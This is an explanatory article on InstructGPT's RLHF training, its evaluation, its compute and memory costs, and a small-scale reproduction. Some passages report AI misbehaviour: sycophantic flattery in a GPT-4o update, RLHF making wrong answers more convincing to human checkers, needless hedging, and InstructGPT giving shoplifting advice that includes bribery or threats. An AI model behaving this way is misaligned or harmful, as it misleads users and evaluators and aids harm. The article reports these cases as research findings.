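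Eight of every nine examples in PPO-ptx were pretraining text, but much less can be enough in supervised fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports a significant reduction in forgetting when pretraining text made up 1% of the data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which replaying old data changes the goal of supervised training, so that the best solution keeps some of the old behavior. With KL-regularized reinforcement learning, replay leaves the goal unchanged and only ensures that old behavior appears in every batch. PPO-ptx is closer to the supervised case because it adds a next-token objective to the reward.

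Replay can also offset some of the extra training it requires. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), small models that had learned English could, with replay, learn Spanish at a high learning rate without the usual forgetting, so they needed fewer updates. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) confirms that replay reduces forgetting, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites that paper as showing that replay can also make training on the new task up to 2.06 times as data-efficient.

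Developers now also choose replay data to protect particular skills. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes training Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, further on new material mixed with some of its original instruction data and responses generated by the model before this training. Such responses are useful when the original training data isn't public, and they protect instruction-following more directly than random web pages would.

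### When the mix is worth its cost

Mixing in pretraining data made sense for OpenAI because it had the data, its customers used one model for many purposes, and doubling the time of phase three added little compute compared with pretraining. With the mix, the 175B model regained most of its losses on SQuADv2 and translation, and labelers' preferences changed little.

A developer starting now should first measure the alignment tax on tasks that users need, with and without worked examples, to separate lost ability from a change of format. If ability has been lost, averaging the policy with its reference model is the remedy that takes the least compute to try. Pretraining data is worth mixing in if averaging gives up too much reward or leaves an important skill damaged, and if suitable text is available. If the loss on held-out pretraining text then climbs during training, the mix needs more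 passages or a higher gamma. For training that rewards only verifiably correct answers, the recent experiments suggest that the tax will often be too small to justify doubling the training time.

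## Judging the finished model

Unlike the benchmarks above, most of what OpenAI's customers asked for has no answer key. Someone has to read a short story or a list of ideas to judge it. OpenAI's main test of InstructGPT was therefore whether people preferred its responses to those of other models.

### How OpenAI set up the test

OpenAI set aside 3,196 test prompts from customers whose prompts it had not used in training. For each prompt, labelers scored responses from several models on a scale of 1 to 7, ranked them, and answered 11 yes-or-no questions about each response, much as they had when producing the training data.

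Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to calculate each model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred its response to that of the 175B supervised baseline. They chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. Against a very weak baseline, every good model would win almost every time, making their differences hard to see.

The test prompts came from users of an early InstructGPT model, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Labelers might also favor a model trained on their own choices, so held-out labelers, who had produced no training data, judged the responses too.

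The researchers tested GPT-3 in two forms, one plain and one with a few-shot prompt, which is a fixed passage placed before each request to get the model to follow instructions. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best passage, and the team used the one with the highest reward model score.

### What each phase added

Labelers liked plain GPT-3 least. GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt did considerably better, the supervised fine-tuned model did better still, and the PPO model did best. Mixing in pretraining text made little difference to labelers' preferences. The table shows how often they preferred the 175B InstructGPT to other models of the same size, with 95% confidence intervals.

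| InstructGPT compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| Supervised baseline | 73% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt | 71% ± 4 |

The Bradley-Terry formula from phase two converts these percentages into gaps in quality. A preference of 85% is a gap of 1.73, and 71% is a gap of 0.90. A good prompt therefore closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without any training. The last two rows are too close to show whether the supervised baseline or few-shot GPT-3 was better at 175B, but the supervised models ranked higher in the researchers' comparison across all sizes.

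FLAN and T0 are large collections of public language tasks with instructions added. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, nearly 80 times the number of demonstrations in phase one, and used the reward model to choose the best version of each. These models scored only about as well as few-shot GPT-3 on the 1-to-7 scale. Public datasets favor tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

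The results changed little on prompts written for GPT-3, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on them. Held-out labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the labelers who had.

### What it means to beat a model 100 times larger

Labelers also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues report that this held even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task, so the smaller model was more useful on these requests.

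The small model had no more knowledge than the large GPT-3. It chose the sensible continuation 55% of the time on HellaSwag, compared with 78% for the large GPT-3, and was much worse at translating French. OpenAI described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. The comparison is between a small model with this training and a large one without it, so it doesn't show that size stops mattering once both have been trained.

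### Made-up facts

Some prompts are closed-domain, meaning that the response should use only information in the prompt, as in a summary. Labelers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses to these prompts and 41% of GPT-3's. This is one of the more dependable results because labelers could check each response against the prompt, but only about 12% of the test set was closed-domain.

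The figures in OpenAI's announcement include the supervised model and are less favorable to reinforcement learning. The rate of made-up facts was 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the supervised model and 17% for InstructGPT. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model even though it made up facts about twice as often.

OpenAI did not explain the increase. One possibility is that the supervised model made up less because it wrote shorter answers, having learned from mostly short demonstrations. Another is that the reward model learned from labelers who had put helpfulness above truthfulness.

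TruthfulQA uses 817 questions to test whether a model repeats common misconceptions, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer of "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative, so the benchmark also measures how many answers are both truthful and informative. These are the automatically scored results for the 175B models.

| | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
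|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 28% | 52% | 76% | 71% |
| Truthful and informative | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the answers more truthful mainly by making them less informative, while PPO improved both. Adding pretraining text to PPO reduced that gain, especially in the 1.3B model. Instructions in the prompt also affected the results. When the researchers told the models to answer "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the 6B PPO model was truthful 93% of the time but both truthful and informative only 19% of the time.

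The table overstates the improvement because trained models scored the answers. Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, told OpenAI that these automatic scores exaggerated PPO's gains. Human raters found what Ouyang and colleagues call small but significant improvements. But they judged the 1.3B PPO-ptx model slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though the automatic scorer counted 29% of its answers as truthful and informative, compared with 19% for GPT-3.

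### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, OpenAI had the models continue 5,000 openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Perspective API, an automatic service, scored the continuations and gave higher scores to more toxic text. The researchers ran the test with no instruction, with a request for polite and unbiased text, and with a request for maximally biased and offensive text. The table shows the average scores for the 175B models.

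| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respect, and much more toxic when it asked for offense. Training had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive. Labelers judged continuations of 1,729 prompts, with and without the request for respect, and also found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 only when the request was included. They rated the supervised model the least toxic but also liked its continuations least, and the researchers suspect that it often wrote very short or broken text. A model can score low on toxicity, or on made-up facts, partly because it writes little.

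The bias tests, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". OpenAI calculated how probable each model found the two versions and reported the entropy, which is 1 bit if they are equally probable and 0.47 if the split is 90 to 10. Higher entropy means less preference for one version over the other. The 175B GPT-3 and InstructGPT scored 0.735 and 0.737 on Winogender, and 0.410 and 0.413 on CrowS-Pairs, so training brought no improvement. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful lowered its entropy on both tests, which counts as more bias.

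Entropy is a crude measure, however, because it falls whenever a model strongly prefers one sentence, even the one that goes against the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias and think the model simply becomes more certain when it has an instruction. Labelers' yes-or-no answers don't settle the question either, because sexual, violent and denigrating responses to customers' prompts were too rare to show a significant difference between models.

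### Faults that remained

The researchers published examples of mistakes by the 175B InstructGPT. They picked the prompts to show particular faults, so the examples don't indicate how common those faults are.

When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect that it accepted the false premise because few training prompts contained one. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight and density. The researchers attribute this hedging partly to their instruction to reward humility. They expect that having people write prompts that provoke such mistakes, then training on the results, could greatly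 reduce both faults.

The model did worse on requests that combined several conditions, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also sometimes answered in English when the request was in another language.

InstructGPT's answer to a question about shoplifting was more worrying. GPT-3 had responded with a list of unrelated questions, but InstructGPT gave advice on avoiding detection and suggested bribing or threatening an employee. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the priority on helpfulness in the training data. The same helpfulness led labelers to prefer InstructGPT's answers to ordinary requests. The overall win rate hardly reflects the harm because few customers asked for help with harmful acts.

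### How far to trust the preferences

The held-out labelers came from the same suppliers as the others and followed OpenAI's detailed instructions, which defined a good response as one that is clear, avoids rambling, corrects false premises, and is something the labeler would like to receive from a customer assistant. The win rates therefore measure how well InstructGPT met OpenAI's standard, as judged by people paid to apply it.

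Later evidence shows that length and formatting also affect people's choices. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same pretrained model into an assistant, then asked people to vote between pairs of anonymous answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner, but this may partly reflect quality, since better models may also write more. After the researchers controlled for formatting and the model's overall strength, the effect of length in the first round of voting was too uncertain to rule out zero. In the second round the effect was clear, and a difference in length of one standard deviation raised the longer answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest to 60%.

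An effect of that size can decide a close comparison. In the first round, NVIDIA's own assistant led the best agent-trained model by 21 rating points, but by only one point after adjustment for length and formatting. Such an effect could not explain an 85% win rate, though it might account for part of InstructGPT's narrower lead over the supervised baseline. Ouyang and colleagues did not adjust for length. Their instruction to avoid overlong answers probably helped, but in the earlier summarization work, adjusting for length lowered the trained model's win rate by about five percentage points.

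People may not know how much features such as length and formatting influence their ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed ratings of 29,347 responses by 1,396 people who had first stated what mattered to them in an AI's answers. Helpfulness and factual accuracy ranked highest. But length, formatting and the wording of refusals predicted the ratings at least as well as the researchers' text-based measures of the stated priorities. Those measures were rough, and people who valued a quality did favor models that other participants thought were strong in it. The study is therefore better evidence that the cause of a rating is hard to infer than that people ignore their own priorities.

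Factual errors are especially easy to overlook. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores give them too little weight, and that people prefer assertive answers. InstructGPT's hedging suggests that instructions to labelers can outweigh this preference, or even overcorrect for it.

Training can also make the judges less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people checked a model's answers before and after it was trained against a reward model. Their error rate rose from 43% to 59% on questions and from 31% to 46% on programs, mostly because wrong answers had become more convincing. A win rate may therefore rise partly because labelers miss more mistakes. When the researchers trained against a more accurate reward, people were misled far less often.

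Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that preferences are most trustworthy when people understand the question in the same way, have stable views and see a clear difference in quality. Views about harm often don't meet these conditions. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from a dataset, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They recommend asking people the same question again later, or in different words, to find out whether they have a settled view.

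The preference for InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 is strong evidence that InstructGPT is better, because it often did the task and GPT-3 often didn't. Small differences between good models are weaker evidence. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, could change which model ranked first. They removed the most influential votes, so losing votes at random would affect the rankings much less. Rankings on another benchmark were more stable, probably because experts judged responses to carefully written prompts.

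### A fault that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because it was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

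A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update got through testing. OpenAI had made several changes at once, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. It launched the update based on the evaluations and user tests. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems even when user tests look good.

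An overall score may not show a fault, for two reasons. The first is that the fault may affect too few prompts to change the score much. In InstructGPT's test set, 3.9% of prompts asked for advice. If a new model went from winning half the comparisons on those prompts to losing all of them, its overall win rate would drop by about two percentage points, no more than the margins of error in the table above. A separate win rate for advice prompts would show the problem.

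Separate reporting doesn't help if people like the fault, and several experiments suggest that people like sycophancy. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that the sycophantic AI understood them best, but not more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users gave an AI with an objective style an average trust rating of 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version.

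InstructGPT's labelers judged replies to other people's requests, so flattery probably had less effect on them than on ChatGPT's users. But none of their 11 yes-or-no questions was about flattery, and the published results can't show whether InstructGPT was sycophantic.

Human preferences don't always push a model toward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the responses people chose were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A test for sycophancy therefore needs prompts for which the tester knows whether the user is right, so that the tester can penalize agreement only when the user is wrong.

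## Computation, memory and tuning costs

OpenAI had to pay for computation as well as labelers. Ouyang and colleagues published three figures for the computation, all for 175B models and measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
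| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

They called the cost of alignment "modest relative to pretraining".

### Where the operations went

OpenAI did not break these totals down, but a common rule of thumb allows an estimate. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Two are for running the model forward, and four are for working backward to find how each weight should change. A model that is only writing or scoring text needs just the two forward operations. For GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3,646 petaflop/s-days, almost exactly the published figure.

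The supervised fine-tuning examples averaged about 450 tokens, including the prompt, so 16 epochs over all 12,725 of them would have needed 1.1 petaflop/s-days. The published figure is 4.9. If every example had filled GPT-3's 2,048-token context, training would have processed 417 million tokens and needed 5.1 petaflop/s-days, which is close to that figure. OpenAI therefore probably padded short examples with blank tokens to the full length, or calculated the figure as if it had. Padding keeps the program simple because every example has the same length, but here it would have wasted more than three-quarters of the arithmetic.

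The table applies the same rule and the same full-length assumption to all three phases. The figures are estimates, not OpenAI's.

| Part | Tokens | Operations per weight and token | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline, 175B | 417 million | 6 | 5.1 |
| Starting model for PPO, 175B | 57 million | 6 | 0.7 |
| Reward model, 6B | Up to 612 million | 6 | Under 0.3 |
| Episodes: updating the policy | 524 million | 6 | 6.4 |
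| Episodes: running the reference model | 524 million | 2 | 2.1 |
| Episodes: generating responses | Up to 524 million | 2 | Up to 2.1 |
| Episodes: 6B reward model and value function | 524 million | 10 for the two together | 0.4 |
| Pretraining text mixed into PPO | 4.2 billion | 6 | 51 |

The last five rows add up to between 60 and 62, depending on how much generation counts, and OpenAI published 60. The episodes account for 9 to 11 of this, so most of the arithmetic in the reinforcement learning phase may have been ordinary next-token training on the 2.05 million pretraining passages. This assumes that each passage had 2,048 tokens. OpenAI did not state the length, but the close match with its published total supports the assumption.

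If OpenAI didn't pad the episodes, they needed even less compute. Prompts averaged 166 tokens, so if responses averaged 200, the episodes would take about 2 petaflop/s-days. The total would then be 53 petaflop/s-days, a worse match for the published figure. Either way, phase three without the pretraining mix would have used no more than about 0.3% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

By the same estimate, the episodes would have taken 21 petaflop/s-days instead of 11 if OpenAI had used a 175B reward model and value function rather than 6B ones.

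### Why the mix only doubled the training time

By this estimate, adding pretraining text multiplied the arithmetic of phase three by about six at 175B, but Ouyang and colleagues report that it only doubled the training time. They did not state which model they timed. Many of their side experiments used the 1.3B policy, and at that size the 6B reward model and value function account for most of the arithmetic in an episode. The episodes would take 0.44 petaflop/s-days and the pretraining text 0.38, so adding the text would nearly double the arithmetic. This would explain the reported doubling if they timed the 1.3B model.

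If the time also only doubled at 175B, the processors must have worked through the episodes at about a fifth of the speed they reached on pretraining text. This is plausible because generating text uses processors inefficiently. When a model trains on an existing passage, it can process all 2,048 tokens together, so each weight fetched from memory is used for many tokens. When it generates text, it must finish one token before starting the next, and it needs all its weights again for each one. A 175B model with 2 bytes per weight has to read 350 GB from memory to add one token to each response, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

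Measurements on an open system fit this explanation. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes Microsoft's software for running all three phases of the InstructGPT procedure. In the third phase, generation made up about 20% of the operations but could take a large part of the time, and for a 1.3B-parameter policy it took most of the time.

### Generation as the bottleneck

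Generating many responses at once speeds up generation because each read of the model's weights adds a token to every response. But responses differ in length, so the batch shrinks as the short ones finish. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured two copies of a model partway through this process. One was still generating 24 responses and produced 1,453 tokens a second, while the other had one response left and produced 103. Moving five responses from the first copy to the second raised their combined speed from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens a second.

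The longest responses cause most of the waiting. Wang and colleagues found that the median response in a million real conversations with language models was 378 tokens, but 5% of responses were longer than 1,373. InstructGPT's limit of about 1,000 tokens limited this problem. The problem is worse with models that write long chains of reasoning before answering.

Estimates of how much of phase three goes to generation vary, but they are all high:

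- Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, measured 80% for a 7B model before they optimized their software. Afterward it was 56% at 7B and 50% at 70B.
- Wang and colleagues put it at more than 68.4%.
- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 60–70%.

Developers have responded mainly by giving generation its own software. Hu and colleagues used vLLM, a program for serving language models to users, which manages memory so that more responses fit in a batch. Wang and colleagues added speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model rejects drafts by a rule that keeps the probabilities of the final text the same as if it had written every token itself, so the method doesn't change what the policy learns from. The best number of drafted tokens depends on how busy the processors are. Checking 24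 drafted tokens per response took too much computation when the batch was full but saved time once only a few responses remained.

### Memory for four models

Phase three also must keep four models in memory. OpenAI stored weights as 16-bit numbers, with 32-bit master copies, and trained with the Adam optimizer, which tracks two running averages for every weight. In the usual arrangement, each weight in training takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the master copy and 8 for Adam's averages. Each weight in a frozen model takes 2 bytes. This gives the following estimates for the largest InstructGPT and for a version in which all four models have 175B weights.

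| Model | Bytes per weight | As OpenAI trained it | All four at 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 2,800 GB | 2,800 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 350 GB | 350 GB |
| Value function | 16 | 96 GB | 2,800 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 12 GB | 350 GB |
| Total | | About 3.3 TB | 6.3 TB |

Holding the first total would take 41 processors with 80 GB of memory each, and holding the second would take 79. Neither total includes the intermediate results (activations) that training stores for the backward pass, or the summary of the text so far that generation stores for every response. OpenAI's running average of the policy's weights would add another 350 to 700 GB, depending on its precision.

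Activations can take almost as much memory as the models. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated that full PPO on a 7B model would need about 220 GB per processor, including 112 GB for the models and 101 GB for activations. The rule above gives 252 GB for four 7B models, more than twice their 112 GB, perhaps because their software divided some of the data among processors. The rule is therefore more useful for comparing setups than for deciding how many processors to rent.

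Santacroce and colleagues also found that PPO needs over three times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning when its four models are the same size. For the 175B InstructGPT, the other three models added only 16% to the memory the policy needed by itself. For the 1.3B policy, which used the same 6B reward model and value function, they raised the total from 21 GB to 131 GB.

A common complaint about PPO is that its value function requires extra computation and memory, and *PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) gives this as one reason developers have moved to methods without one. The value function accounted for about 3% of both the memory and the episodes' arithmetic in the 175B InstructGPT, but about two-thirds of the arithmetic and nearly three-quarters of the memory in the 1.3B version.

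Moving data between processors also takes time. Training a large model works best with its weights divided among many processors, but generation is often faster with fewer divisions and more copies, so the program has to rearrange the policy's weights in every iteration. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that this means moving 140 GB for a 70B policy, which can take up to 36.4% of an iteration when training and generation run on separate processors. For a 175B policy, it would mean moving 350 GB per iteration, and InstructGPT's training had 500 iterations.

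Placing the models involves a similar compromise. If the policy and the value function have their own processors, they can train at the same time, but in one example from Sheng and colleagues those processors stood idle for a third of each iteration. If the models share processors, they must run one after another, and each has less memory available. Some data can also move to the computer's main memory, which is slower but much cheaper. Hu and colleagues provide a setup for training a 70B policy on 16 processors, with Adam's averages kept in main memory. Otherwise, four 70B models would need about 2.5 TB, roughly twice what 16 processors with 80 GB each can hold.

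### What the search for settings cost

The published figures of 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days are each for a single training run, but OpenAI had to try several learning rates to find good ones. The table gives estimates of the compute needed at 175B parameters if every run were completed.

| Search | Runs | Petaflop/s-days each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 5 | 4.9 | 25 |
| Starting model for PPO | 3 | 0.7 | 2 |
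| PPO-ptx | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| All | 10 | | 147 |

The three runs that OpenAI kept took about 66 petaflop/s-days, so the search used up to 2.2 times as much compute as the final models. If OpenAI stopped bad runs early, the search used less. But the table leaves out crashed runs, the search for the baseline's number of epochs, and plain PPO without pretraining text. Plain PPO would add about 20 petaflop/s-days if OpenAI tried both learning rates there too.

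The models that OpenAI trained only for comparison may have taken almost as much compute as the two PPO-ptx runs. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 twice on FLAN and twice on T0, using about a million examples or more each time. If every example were full length, these four runs would take around 107 petaflop/s-days, but many examples were probably much shorter.

Experiments on small models take far less compute. A full PPO-ptx run at 1.3B takes about 0.8 petaflop/s-days, so OpenAI could do more than 70 of them with the compute needed for one at 175B. It therefore made sense to tune the batch size, beta and gamma on the small model, despite the risk that the best values would differ at full size. Testing five values of beta would take about 4 petaflop/s-days at 1.3B and 300 at 175B.

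Adding a hypothetical 100 small runs to everything above gives about 360 petaflop/s-days, or 10% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. OpenAI's description, which also covers experimental runs, still holds for that total. But anyone who budgets from the 1.6% figure will probably need several times that much compute unless they already know the right settings.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, found in March 2026 that final training runs made up a small share of spending on research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It also notes that experiments use processors less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Experiments therefore account for a larger share of spending than of computing operations.

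### Measured times and prices

OpenAI did not publish how long InstructGPT took to train or how many processors it used. For the earlier summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning on their 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 32 GPUs (the processors these models train on) running for ten days.

Three years later, Yao and colleagues reported completing phase three for a model of the same size in 4.1 hours on eight GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-days. Their DeepSpeed-Chat run had only 131,900 episodes, whereas the summarization policy trained on a million, with four passes over each batch and a reward model and value function as large as the policy. GPU time per episode still fell from about 28 seconds to 0.9. Newer processors, smaller supporting models and better software probably all contributed.

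Yao and colleagues also timed each phase separately, using a reward model with only 350 million weights.

| Policy | GPUs | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three | Phase three's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 1 | 48 minutes | 11 minutes | 1.2 hours | 55% |
| 13B | 8 | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes | 10.8 hours | 80% |
| 66B | 64 | 82 minutes | 5 minutes | 7.5 hours | 84% |

Their largest test ran phase three on a 175B model in 20 hours with 64 GPUs and cost $5,120 on Microsoft's cloud, at $4 per GPU-hour. It processed 135 million tokens. At ten operations per weight and token (six to update the policy, two to run the reference model and two to generate responses), that is about 2.7 petaflop/s-days, compared with 60 for InstructGPT's PPO-ptx run. At the same speed and price, the PPO-ptx run would have taken about 1,170 GPU-days and cost around $112,000, almost the same as the middle estimate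 for the reward model's rankings. The ten tuning runs would have cost about $275,000. Both estimates are probably somewhat high, because most of the operations in PPO-ptx were pretraining updates, which run faster than episodes.

Estimates of GPU time from one test can be badly wrong for another. When Hu and colleagues ran their own tuned copy of DeepSpeed-Chat on a 70B model, 1,024 prompts took 10,407 seconds on 32 GPUs, or 93 GPU-hours. The figures from Yao and colleagues for a 66B model imply 3.7 GPU-hours for the same number of prompts, about 25 times less. The two teams used different processors and base models, and Yao's team reduced GPU time by using a tiny reward model and 256-token answers. Developers can get a reliable estimate by timing a few iterations with the real run's models and response lengths.

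Training speed also depends heavily on the software. The OpenRLHF system finished the same 70B test in 4,489 seconds, 2.3 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, and was 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast across four model sizes. Sheng and colleagues later reported that HybridFlow processed 1.53 to 20.57 times as much data per second as earlier systems, including both of these. The upper figure comes from the most favorable case, so it is a poor guide to the speedup in a typical run.

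### Whether the cost is still modest

In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, reported that the leading developers still generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. A later SemiAnalysis article, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describes the same developers as intensely focused on increasing that spending. According to that article, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its improvements came only from later stages of training.

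Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more computation than pretraining the model it started from. The article presents this as the new pattern at all the leading developers, but one company's disclosure doesn't establish that. The examples from OpenAI show that reinforcement learning has become more important, but not what share of computation it takes.

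Much of the growth comes from longer tasks. An agent working on a difficult problem may write a million tokens before a program checks whether it succeeded. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that a single pass-or-fail result at the end gives the model less than one bit of information. It estimates that such training provides around a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. InstructGPT's responses had at most about 1,000 tokens, so its 256,000 episodes together produced at most about as much text as 256 episodes of a million tokens each.

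"Modest relative to pretraining" is therefore no longer a safe general description of reinforcement learning on language models. It probably still holds for what OpenAI was describing, a short run on human preferences with brief responses and a model that has already had extensive pretraining. Even then, a small share of a huge pretraining budget can be more than most developers can afford. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still lists computational cost among the field's persistent problems.

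## Reproducing the pipeline at small scale and spotting failure

OpenAI did not release InstructGPT's data, weights or code, so nobody outside the company can repeat its training exactly. The company did release data, code and a trained 1.3B model from its 2020 summarization project, which went through the same three phases. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, by Shengyi Huang and colleagues, reproduces that project with this material. Their code, models and training logs are public, including the logs of failed runs.

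Summarization is also a good task for a first attempt. The responses are short, so training is quick. A bad summary usually leaves out something important, gets something wrong or makes something up, and those faults are much easier to spot than a mistake in 800 lines of generated code.

### The reproduction's setup and results

The team trained models from the open pretrained Pythia family, with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B weights, on machines with eight H100 GPUs. They trained each size with four random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples and the tokens the policy samples. They used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in every phase, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate rate for each.

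| Phase | Data | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 116,722 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, one epoch | 128 | About 910 |
| Reward model | 92,858 comparisons, one epoch | 64 | About 1,450 |
| PPO | 1 million episodes, four passes over each batch | 512 | About 7,800 |

PPO reused the posts from the first phase, so each one came up between eight and nine times. β was 0.05, λ was 0.95 and the sampling temperature was 0.7. The rule of thumb used above for InstructGPT's computation gives roughly 2.6 petaflop/s-days for PPO on a 6.9B model and 0.4 on a 1B model, including padding. PPO for the largest InstructGPT model took 60.

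The reward models improved with size:

| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Reddit summaries | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy on news summaries | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | About 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

The reward models had never trained on news, so the second row is encouraging. The Reddit test was also harder than the training data because its summaries came from 241 pairings of models, compared with 47 in training.

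The test comparisons include labelers' confidence ratings from 1 to 9, which are easy to misread. The 6.9B reward model was right 79.5% of the time at a rating of 1 and 76.5% at 9, but only 58.9% at 4 and 58.1% at 6. The team took 1 to mean very low confidence and could not explain the high accuracy there. The figures would make sense if 1 and 9 each meant certainty about a different summary and the middle ratings meant doubt. If so, discarding the lowest ratings as unreliable would remove some of the clearest judgments.

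After PPO, the best 6.9B policy's summaries beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 was the judge, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the human preferences that OpenAI reported. By the same judge, the 2.8B and 6.9B policies also did better than OpenAI's released 1.3B model. PPO made the summaries longer, and longer summaries won more often, so some of the gain came with length. But PPO still beat supervised fine-tuning among summaries of similar length.

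### Teaching the model to stop

A language model ends a response by producing an end-of-text token. Training programs use padding tokens to fill out short examples. Many pretrained models have no padding token, so a common shortcut is to use the end-of-text token for both. The program then treats every end-of-text token as padding and ignores it when computing the supervised loss. As a result, the model never learns to stop and often keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. The team gave padding its own token, and their final models always learned to end their summaries.

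The *Training FAQ*, an older guide from Hugging Face, which maintains the TRL training library, recommends the shortcut when generating text for PPO. The shortcut is harmless there if the program correctly tracks where each response ends, but the setting can easily carry over into supervised training.

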